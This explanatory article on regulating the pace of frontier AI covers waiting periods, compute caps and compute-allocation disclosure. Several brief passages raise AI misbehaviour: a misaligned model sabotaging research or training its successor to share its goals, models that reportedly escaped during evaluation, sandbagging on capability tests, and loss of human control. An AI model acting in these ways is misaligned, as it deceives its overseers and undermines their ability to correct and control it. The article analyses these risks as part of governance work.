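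During the wait, SB 27 would let the developer evaluate the model, train it further, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security work. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve how it designs and trains other models. Anthropic's rule is similar, and Parekh notes that safety and security work can use a new model immediately. annawang would permit only safety testing, except that in an emergency the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model already doing damage.

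| Version | Length | Models covered | What the developer may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal law | 60 to 90 days at first | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Use the model to improve future frontier models |
| Anthropic's voluntary rule | 14 days | Each model that advances the frontier | Use it for research aimed at more capable models |
| California's SB 27 | Not yet set | Over 10^25 operations, largest developers only | Automate frontier research, or improve it with the model's output |
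| Checkpoint-filing design | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Models well ahead of the last one to finish its wait | Use it internally for anything except safety testing |
| Nine-month rule | About 270 days | All models | Use it to conduct or assist AI research |

These versions all let the company train its next model during the wait. annawang considered stopping that training too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and better methods would accumulate in the meantime.

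Most versions also let customers use a model before the company's own researchers can. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit, because the public would learn what a model can do before it starts speeding up research inside the company. But a startup could then use the model for AI research without waiting, and Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the developer. Applying the wait to customers as well would prevent this, but it would also delay their AI research.

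To check compliance with a waiting period, an auditor would look at what a model had been doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. Detailed compute records, like those Larsen and Dean propose, could help. Enforcement looks weak in SB 27 as introduced. Independent checks on the companies' compute reports would begin only in October 2028, a year and a half after the wait took effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit until then. Only the state's attorney general could bring a case, and the penalties are civil.

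Besides slowing the loop, the rule is meant to give people time to examine a model before it can influence the next one. A badly misaligned model with a role in research might sabotage the work or train its successor to share its goals. annawang wants the wait to grow over time because some problems take longer to appear, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory. A wait would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was evaluating its models when they escaped, and every version of the rule permits evaluation.

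### How much time a wait buys

Suppose the next generation of models would take *R* days of research with the old model. The new model multiplies research speed by *s*, and the rule keeps it out of research for *w* days. Without the rule, the company needs *R/s* days. With the rule, and a wait shorter than *R*, researchers get through *w* days' worth of work at the old speed and do the rest at the new speed, which takes *w + (R − w)/s* days in total. The difference is *w(1 − 1/s)*. If the wait is longer than *R*, the company builds the whole next generation with the old model, and any further days of waiting add nothing. So

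$$\text{delay} = \min(w, R)\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right).$$

Take *R* as 180 days. Without a rule, the next generation arrives after 150 days if *s* is 1.2 and after 60 days if *s* is 3. The waits add this much:

| Wait | Added delay, *s* = 1.2 | Added delay, *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 9.3 days |
| 75 days | 12.5 days | 50 days |
| 270 days | 30 days | 120 days |

The 75 days are the middle of Amodei's range. If a new model doesn't speed up research at all, *s* equals 1 and the rule causes no delay. As *s* grows, the delay approaches the full length of the wait, because each day without the new model loses a day of much faster work. The AI Futures Project thinks this could win over people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development, since the rule will hardly affect anyone if they are right.

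METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before gives a rough idea of *s* today. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the doubling compares late 2026 with a period that ended in October 2025, and Anthropic finished several models in between. If four generations had contributed equally, each would have multiplied the speed by only about 1.2. An *s* of 3 describes a future in which models do most of the research.

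In that future the delays would also accumulate. Suppose that every generation needs the same amount of research, and that each new model triples the speed again. Counting from the day the company finishes the first model, its successors arrive on these days:

| Wait | First successor | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | 87 | 89 |
| 14 days | 69 | 99 | 115 | 121 |
| 75 days | 110 | 170 | 200 | 220 |
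| 270 days | 180 | 300 | 360 | 420 |

In the top row, the gaps shrink so fast that infinitely many models would arrive within 90 days. No real process behaves this way, but the row shows what people fear about recursive self-improvement. A waiting period prevents this because the speed of research on any given day then depends on models at least as old as the waiting period. Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

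Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's results from the same exercise with much more detailed models. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous, since it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimates also have wide uncertainty.

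Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because, as in the formula, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. On these estimates, Amodei's waiting period would add about four months, whereas in September he had hoped that pacing would add a year or two.

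All these figures rest on uncertain assumptions about how research works. The simple formula leaves out diminishing returns, which make each generation harder to reach than the last. It also applies the same speedup to all research, and so omits bottlenecks such as scarce chips. Staff could shorten the delay by saving up tasks for the new model until the wait ended. Measuring *s* properly for a new model also requires letting it do some of the research that the rule forbids.

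The forecasters' models also leave things out. In *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a variant of the AI Futures Project's model, AI improves only slowly at judging whether a promising experimental result has real value, because that is hard to measure and therefore hard to train. The variant puts the white-collar milestone in February 2029, but the date would be June 2027 if AI improved at this judgement as fast as at more measurable parts of research. If the slower version is right, *s* is lower and a waiting period adds less time, though there would be more time to begin with.

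### What Anthropic has done so far

The 14-day wait was one of several steps that Anthropic announced with Amodei's essay. According to Parekh, the company also:

- postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest
- stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve
- began moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of its most senior capability leads, after dozens had already moved
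- restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models

Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He says that no incident prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic might extend it. He wants to use the time to improve alignment and make the model's weights harder to steal. He also argues that six weeks is a lot in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

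Anthropic has postponed one pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by six weeks. The postponement may matter a lot commercially, but it probably does little to delay dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of only 2 to 3 days, and Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues, and researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods, so the run should start from a better position in January than it would have in November. They can also keep training their existing models. The 14-day wait is much shorter, but it would apply to every new model, which helps explain why Lifland expects it to achieve more over time.

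This estimate covers only the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. If the six-week delay greatly improved security, it could be worthwhile even with little change to that date. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the delay had this effect.

### Capping the gain itself

A waiting period affects capability indirectly. A regulator could instead limit capability gains directly, by choosing a measure of capability and forbidding developers to raise it by more than a set amount each quarter or year. From July 2027, SB 27 would let California's Office of Emergency Services limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. In *RTFB* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this could lead to full speed limits and even absolute ceilings on capability.

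The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, is the usual candidate for the measure. The AI Futures Project suggests that a regulator could use such a score to adjust other limits, tightening them when progress was too fast. Alternatively, a rule could bar any model above a certain score from AI research, whatever its age. The group thinks a fixed ceiling would be feasible in a single country only if it were fairly high.

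METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a cap on growth would depend on details of measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this drop might have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If a law had capped growth at 1.5 times the historical rate, Anthropic would have been over the limit on the 1.9 estimate but within it on the 1.4 estimate, so it would have had reason to argue for the lower one.

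METR also had eleven weeks inside Anthropic to study one number, which is access few regulators would get. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its staff found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. A published cap would run into the same problem whenever a company disputed its score.

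A simple threshold is also open to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities that matter most for such a threshold were becoming harder to measure. One general difficulty is that a model that already solves nearly every task in a benchmark can improve a great deal without its score rising.

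A company under a cap would have reason to train its model to underperform on tests of AI research, a practice called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by briefly training the model on research tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's records for signs of sandbagging. Private benchmarks would also make the tests harder to game. But these measures don't help a developer whose model turns out better than expected and exceeds the limit. That developer would need to know whether to lock the model away, weaken it or wait for the next quarter.

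A fixed-length waiting period is easier to administer because a regulator can check dates. Amodei's version loses part of that advantage because it applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

### Objections to waiting periods

The exemption for safety and security is an obvious weak point because safety and capability research overlap. If a new model spends its 14 days finding faults in the company's training software, that is security work, but it may also make the next training run go more smoothly. A determined company could get a good deal of capability research done by labeling it safety work. The AI Futures Project would rather have no exemptions than ones that are too complicated or too easy to game. The drawback of having none is that the people trying to make the new model safe would have to work with an older, weaker assistant.

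Häggström argues that the waits are far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. Anthropic's promise would then delay that outcome by 84 days. Since progress doesn't stop, the formula gives a shorter delay, at most 56 days if *s* is 3. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its competitors have to do the same. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, unconditionally. Lifland is more forgiving of the short wait, partly because Anthropic will get practice at running one. But he too wants the law to require a longer wait, and his group would prefer to pause AI research while the US seeks an international agreement.

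Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued in September that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He wrote this before the waiting period appeared, but the voluntary version fits his description fairly well, since nobody can compel Anthropic to keep it. It may also cause little delay if the company would have spent much of the 14 days testing the model anyway. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed.

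The charge is less convincing against a legally required waiting period. The wait would hurt a company most when its new model was especially good at research, and that company could well be Anthropic. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about SB 27, which places meaningful restrictions only on frontier developers. He now supports the bill, though a year ago he would have been too worried about clumsy implementation to do so. Some employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also welcomed it.

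The wait may also start too late or have too little effect at first. One member of the AI Futures Project gives May 2027 as his median date for AI that fully automates AI research, a month after SB 27's wait would begin, and his colleagues' medians fall later that year. Until models speed up research much more than they do now, a wait of a few weeks sets a company back only days. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore recommends combining the wait with a cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research. The cap would immediately slow a company's research, including work its people do with older models, and the wait would matter more as AI took over the research.

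## Limits on the compute used for capability research

Unlike a waiting period, which restricts which models may help with research, a limit on compute restricts how much research a company can do, whether people or AI systems plan the experiments. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed requiring each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, including the training of new models.

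The percentages are only examples, and a regulator would adjust them after measuring how fast capabilities were rising. Either minimum could slow research by itself if it were high enough. The group combines the two so that companies keep most of their revenue while safety research grows. It is confident that strong limits would be worthwhile by the time AI reaches "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI. Its members disagree about whether to impose them sooner.

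In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence, over four years (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). OpenAI has bought so many chips since then that the pledged amount would now be a small share of its compute. Gan also cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. A minimum of 25% of all compute would be several times that.

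### Why companies would have to publish the safety work

Companies could relabel capability research as safety research to meet a plain safety minimum, just as they could to qualify for a safety exemption from a waiting period. A regulator would then have to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to check whether the company has published the work, which is much easier.

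Suppose a team finds a way to make training 10% cheaper. If the company has to publish the method, it pays for the experiments and its rivals get the method free. It would do better to run the project on the 5% of its compute that it can keep private, where the discovery would give it an advantage. But this incentive affects only a company's advantage over others, and a published discovery still moves the whole field forward. In its modelling, the group assumes that the 25% of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research, which doubles the effective research share from 5% to 10%.

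Requiring publication would also make some of the safety research worse. The most relevant experiments use a company's real production code and newest algorithms, and a company won't run those experiments if it must publish the details. Researchers might instead study simplified systems that behave differently from the ones companies actually use.

As a compromise, the group proposes starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities. Companies would publish all results and most code, but could hold back agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to allow further redactions. The auditors would see everything and ensure that any capability gains were made public. The minimum would rise towards 25% once the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

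The group also regards a private safety minimum as a competitive option. Auditors would judge whether the work was really safety research and estimate how much the company's models could gain from it. This would protect production secrets, but auditors would have to make the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

### What a fixed share does as compute grows

Larsen and Dean illustrate a milder limit, in which capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. That divides research compute by 3.3. But the 20% is a share of a growing total, so the amount of research compute starts to climb again at once. If the total grows by a factor *g* each year and the share falls from *x₀* to *x₁*, research compute returns to its old level after

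$$t = \frac{\ln(x_0/x_1)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

With total compute tripling every year, that takes about 13 months. Growth has recently been faster at Anthropic, which spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion of a year earlier, according to the registration statement that Gan cites. At fourfold growth, the company would be back where it started in about 10 months. Gan treats this as a fast case, since Anthropic was growing unusually quickly and spending is an imperfect measure of chips.

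| Research share falls from 66% to | Research compute divided by | Months to recover, compute tripling yearly | Months to recover, compute quadrupling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3 | 13 | 10 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 21 | 16 |
| 5% | 13.2 | 28 | 22 |

The cut still matters after those months have passed, because without the rule the company would have had 3.3 times as much research compute on that later date too. A fixed share reduces the amount of research without changing its growth rate. It also ties research to sales. Under the 70/25/5 split, a company that wants one more chip for capability research has to run 14 more for customers and five more for safety.

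Cutting research compute by a given factor slows progress by less than that factor, because companies presumably drop their least promising experiments first. In Gan's model, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of compute, so half the compute gives about 71% of the pace. In his scenario, total compute doubles every six months, and progress from Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts takes 18 months at full speed. Halving the research share of compute from 50% to 25% adds 4.1 months. Without compute growth, the same cut would add 7.5 months.

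A rough estimate from the same equations is that the 70/25/5 split would lengthen the 18 months to about 28, counting the safety work's contribution to capabilities. Most of the extra time comes early. The company reaches the midpoint of Gan's capability scale after about 25 months instead of 15, and covers the second half in 3.7 months instead of 2.9. The AI Futures Project finds the same pattern in its more detailed model. Its nine-month waiting rule allows faster progress than these minimums at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

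### Absolute caps, rising caps and taxes

A regulator could instead cap research compute, either at a fixed level or at one that rises on a schedule. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, uses 66 for capability research and quadruples its total every year.

| Rule | Research compute at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 264 | 1,056 |
| Share fixed at 20% | 20 | 80 | 320 |
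| Cap that starts at 20 and doubles yearly | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Cap fixed at 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The constant cap gets much stricter over time. After two years, it allows about 2% of the compute the company would otherwise have used for capability research. It also creates the largest overhang, because by then the company has 1,580 units of compute in other uses.

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof prefers caps that rise over time. The argument depends on "critical windows", ranges of capability in which preparation does the most good because the dangerous systems are close enough to study. Because nobody knows in advance where these windows lie, a strict cap could hold a company below one, where the extra time is less useful, while a rising cap lets it move through the window slowly. A regulator could also adjust how fast the cap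 rises as evidence arrived.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, reach a related conclusion using a theoretical model in which people learn about a technology's dangers partly by developing it and partly by waiting. Restraint now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous. They show that a speed limit that adapts to what people have learned works regardless of the firm's preferences or how it learns. The result supports adjustable limits over constant ones, though they add that AI may still be some way from needing either.

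A tax raises the price of research compute and lets each company decide how much to buy. Companies would drop the projects they valued least, whereas a cap may force them to drop valuable ones. But a government can't be sure how much research a given tax would prevent. Companies will also pay more for compute as research becomes more productive, so a constant tax rate would restrain research less just as AI began to speed up its own development. felipecalerof sees some benefit in this, because the weakening restraint releases part of the overhang gradually.

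He would combine a hard cap on each company's yearly research compute with a progressive tax on the range just below it. Small developers would pay nothing. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one huge model, and a run of that size would be hard to disguise as serving customers. A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it could manage faster progress safely. He rejects tradable permits like those governments use for carbon because the harm from a unit of compute, unlike that from a tonne of carbon, depends on where it is used.

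A tax could also pay for safety research. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the fact that US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. According to Gan, Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Such a tax would do little to move compute out of capability research, since it would fall equally on chips that serve customers.

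Any of these limits could be set to take effect only after some trigger. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm. Once a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. This avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless, but a regulator would have to recognise in time that a company had crossed a threshold.

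### Gan's model: who should give up the compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from serving customers or from capability research. He models one company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers.

The danger he has in mind is a permanent loss of human control over AI. If *F* is the capability reached so far, the danger per month is

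$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

The term *h* is the danger of having a model of that capability in use for a month. The term *k* is the danger of each further step in capability, so it counts for more per month when progress is fast. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Each addition of about 0.69 to *S* halves all later danger. Knowledge accumulates at the rate

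$$\dot S = \sigma\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{s/0.05}\right),$$

where *s* is the share of compute in safety research and *σ* is how much a month of ordinary safety work achieves. Half of the learning therefore happens without any dedicated compute, for example from watching models in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company.

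If customers give up the compute, every capability arrives on its original date, only with more safety knowledge behind it. If capability research gives it up, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each level, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. Gan runs the calculation for two views of how dangerous full speed is:

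| Rule | Catastrophe, if 75% at full speed | Catastrophe, if 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 14.8% for safety, taken from customers | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| More for safety early and less later, taken from customers | 51.0% | 13.8% |
| The same, with some taken from research | 50.1% | 13.4% |

Much of the benefit comes from doing safety work early. The better rules put more than a third of all compute into safety at the beginning, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models and customers lose little by going without. The safety share then falls, and in the customer-funded version it is back at 5% by the midpoint. Knowledge gained early also protects people during all the later stages. The rule removes about half of the total danger in both columns, so they amount to a single finding.

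The last row assumes that customers could not use the compute released when capability research ends. If they could use all of it, they would lose a great deal from a late finish, and taking compute from research would hardly improve the result. Gan puts the break-even point at 63.5%. Taking compute from customers does less harm than taking it from research only if customers would end up with a larger share of compute than that. A regulator willing to take more from customers should also take some from research, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. Once customers lose more than about 30% of services, taking compute from research does less harm in either case.

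Gan's baseline favours taking compute from customers, while the AI Futures Project would give customers much more of it. Their recommendations are closer when Gan's model is applied to actual spending. In his model, research should give up compute once it takes more than 64% of the total. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that a company like Anthropic should slow its capability work before rationing customers further. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the true research share could be below 64%.

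The fall from 75% to 51% depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chooses *σ* so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, which assumes that a year of ordinary safety work achieves a lot. If the pause cut it only to 50%, the customer-funded rule would leave a 58% risk instead of 51%. He also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts, perhaps because such systems help to control their successors. If the danger continued at its final level and faded only as knowledge grew, even a constant safety share of 14.5% would leave a 99% chance of catastrophe.

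The model is more useful for comparing rules than for predicting risk. Changing the starting level of danger doesn't affect which source of compute is cheaper. The model also assumes that a regulator can see and enforce the shares, and it includes only one company.

### How rivals change the effect

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to win, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but slows the company down. When the same total resources are split among more companies, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

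Once the number of companies passes a critical point, they keep racing even though AGI has become a bad bet for all of them. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, reports their explanation that a disaster would harm a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This may also explain why a company might sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race.

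Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, in their model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources also make AGI more dangerous when there are many companies, but less dangerous when there are few, because companies then use enough of them for safety. Limiting compute when there are few companies could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. They also find that mergers, binding promises to go slowly or a cautious public AI project could sometimes work better.

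Nobody knows whether today's market is above or below the critical number. A minimum for safety research reduces the problem, because a company can't respond to the limit by cutting its safety research below that minimum. A chip tax or a ban on new data centres gives no such protection, since it also reduces the compute available for safety research. Company-level caps could still increase the number of close competitors, because they restrict the leaders first, as felipecalerof notes, and let followers catch up.

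### Better algorithms, bad timing and outside data

Better algorithms would weaken these limits, just as they would weaken a pause's compute threshold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms let a unit of compute achieve about 3.5 times as much each year. At that rate, a company whose training compute was cut by a factor of 3.3 could match its old models within a year without buying more chips.

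The reply is that better algorithms come largely from experiments, which need the compute that the rule takes away. This is the main reason to limit all research compute and not just large training runs, which make up only about a tenth of it according to the OpenAI figures for 2024. Limiting all of it should lower the 3.5 figure too, though nobody knows by how much. Some progress would still continue. The AI Futures Project expects people to keep finding cheaper ways to run models even if every chip were used to serve customers, and a company could also learn from research that others publish.

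The group's own main objection is that a constant share slows development most while AI is fairly weak. The group thinks time is worth more later, when the risks are greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research. In Gan's model, by contrast, the best time to cut capability research is usually the start, because an early delay pushes back every dangerous level that follows. But his baseline assumes that a month of safety work achieves as much with weak models as with strong ones. If stronger models made safety research several times more productive, the case for saving the delay until later would be much better.

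Early limits also give companies practice and leave less for competitors to steal while security is still poor. A regulator could start with a loose limit and tighten it as capabilities rose, although companies would resist tightening most when their research was most valuable.

Companies could also get around the limit by using customer compute for research. A company could sell another firm access to its model, have that firm generate training data with it, and buy the data back, so that all the compute involved would be recorded as serving a customer. Or it could train on its ordinary customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would prevent both by forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on any data produced while serving customers. But this would also stop companies from learning from ordinary use, and a company that expected the rule could still generate a large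 stock of data before it took effect.

felipecalerof would count as research any compute that a company controls or pays for and whose output helps its research. He would also add up the compute of related firms, so that a company couldn't split itself in two to get a second allowance. Larsen and Dean list outside compute and misclassified research among the loopholes that worry them most, because companies under pressure could drift into either without anyone deciding to cheat.

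## Disclosing what companies spend on safety and on capability

These limits would work only if someone outside the company knew how it was using its chips. Developers now decide how much of that to reveal, and they usually reveal little. A disclosure rule would make them report it regularly. Some people want such a rule as groundwork for a speed limit. Others hope companies would behave better simply because people could see what they were doing.

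### Money, compute and staff

"Spending on safety" could mean money, compute or people. Accountants already track money, and a money figure covers salaries, chips and outside grants alike. But it rises with pay, even if nobody does more safety work. Compute is easier for an outsider to check, though it misses work that needs few chips, such as designing tests or planning for an emergency. Staff numbers show who does the work, but they become less useful once AI systems do much of it. Anthropic's trial of automated safety research used only about $18,000 of compute, which would barely register in the company's accounts, and the agents wouldn't appear in a headcount.

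A company can also change the percentage it reports by choosing which total to divide by. The hypothetical company in Larsen and Dean uses 4% of its compute for research with little effect on capabilities, which is about 6% of its research compute. If the company also counts its misuse classifiers as safety work, the figure becomes 8% of all compute, or 11% of the compute that is neither idle nor serving customers. All four figures are accurate, so a single percentage means little without the full breakdown.

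Listed companies must report their total research and development expense, but US accounting rules don't require them to say what the research was for. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported $49.3 billion for 2024, and Meta reported $43.9 billion. Alphabet's total includes self-driving cars and Meta's includes virtual-reality headsets, and neither company's annual report gives a figure for AI safety. Anthropic's registration statement is more useful, since Gan could use it to work out how little of the company's compute spending goes to serving paying customers. The best number on safety itself is probably still Anthropic's one-week estimate of 6% of research compute.

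Information about staff tends to come out piecemeal. Anthropic's November announcement about moving staff to safety work is hard to interpret without knowing how many people already did such work. Sometimes the only source is a former employee. In Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the number of staff at the company working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

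### Two attempts to name a number

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its secured compute to aligning superintelligence, the most specific pledge any developer had made. Less than a year later, both leaders of the team meant to receive it, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get enough compute. In Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

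Nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%, according to Kahn's sources. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 chips for four years, or a total that OpenAI could deliver mostly at the end. The pledge also shrank as a share of OpenAI's compute as the company bought more chips. If its compute tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total by 2026.

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, so that safety spending would rise as those budgets grew. If Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company applied that share to its research compute, safety would rise from 4% of all compute to about 23%, close to the 25% minimum that the AI Futures Project has suggested. But the proposal was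 about budgets, not compute, and "ethical use" covers work that Larsen and Dean might not count. People would have to agree on what to measure and which work counts before anyone could say whether a company had met the target.

### From a log of jobs to a published figure

Verified compute allocation disclosure is the most developed answer to these problems. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports, ideally with government support. Larsen and Dean published a procedure for doing this a week later.

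The company would start by logging everything its chips do, measured in chip-hours. For each research job, the log would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and datasets involved. It would also link the job to any AI agent that started it and to any further jobs that the job started. An agent may launch many experiments without a person approving each one, and these links would let an auditor trace them back to a project. For inference, the log would record the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output was later used in training. It would normally also keep the transcript, unless the customer's contract bars the company from retaining data.

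The company then converts time on different chips into one unit, such as an hour on an Nvidia H100. The conversion ratio affects the reported share of compute that goes to each activity. Suppose a company serves customers with 100,000 H100s and does research on 50,000 newer chips. Research takes 50% of the compute if each newer chip counts as two H100s, and 60% if each counts as three. Both ratios would be defensible, because a newer chip could well be twice as fast at one task and three times as fast at another. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the ratios they use.

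Next, AI systems and staff sort the jobs into categories and estimate how much compute was idle. The published result might look like Larsen and Dean's example:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output later helps to train models | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
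| Idle | 7% |

The 2% is there because conversations with customers can also serve as training data. Adding it to the 64% gives 66%, which is presumably why Larsen and Dean start from 66% when they discuss limits.

They suggest publishing such a breakdown every two weeks, along with the method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, drawn at random so that projects using more compute are more likely to come up. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the compute in that category really went to capability research, and that readers would recognise such a project from its description. The chance of at least one appearing in a sample of 30 is

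$$1-(1-q)^{30}.$$

If a tenth of the compute is in the wrong category, the chance is 96%. If only a fiftieth is, the chance is 45% for one report but more than 90% over two months of reports. The sample would therefore be a good check on careless labelling, but a weaker one on a company determined to mislead, because the company writes the descriptions.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. According to Lifland, the auditor must confirm both that the chips it can see are doing what the company says and that the company isn't using other chips it can't see. The second task may be harder, since even an accurate log of 90% of a company's chips contains no information about the rest.

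Cloud providers could help with part of this. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper, describes how they could use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to estimate how much compute a customer's job uses and whether it is large-scale training or inference. That would give auditors a record the developer didn't write. But the distinction between training and inference is cruder than the one between capability and safety, and a company such as Google runs its own data centres, so auditors would have no independent provider to ask. For compute in general, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists amount and allocation among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon.

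### Why other rules might need the same records

Lifland thinks nearly every way of slowing development, short of switching off the chips, depends on this kind of disclosure. A cap on research compute obviously does. A waiting period does too, because an auditor would have to confirm that no internal job was running the restricted model, which requires knowing what all the internal jobs are. The auditor would also have to check that nobody outside was using the model to do research for the developer. Rules that require particular safeguards have a similar problem, since a company could switch the safeguards off on chips that nobody monitors.

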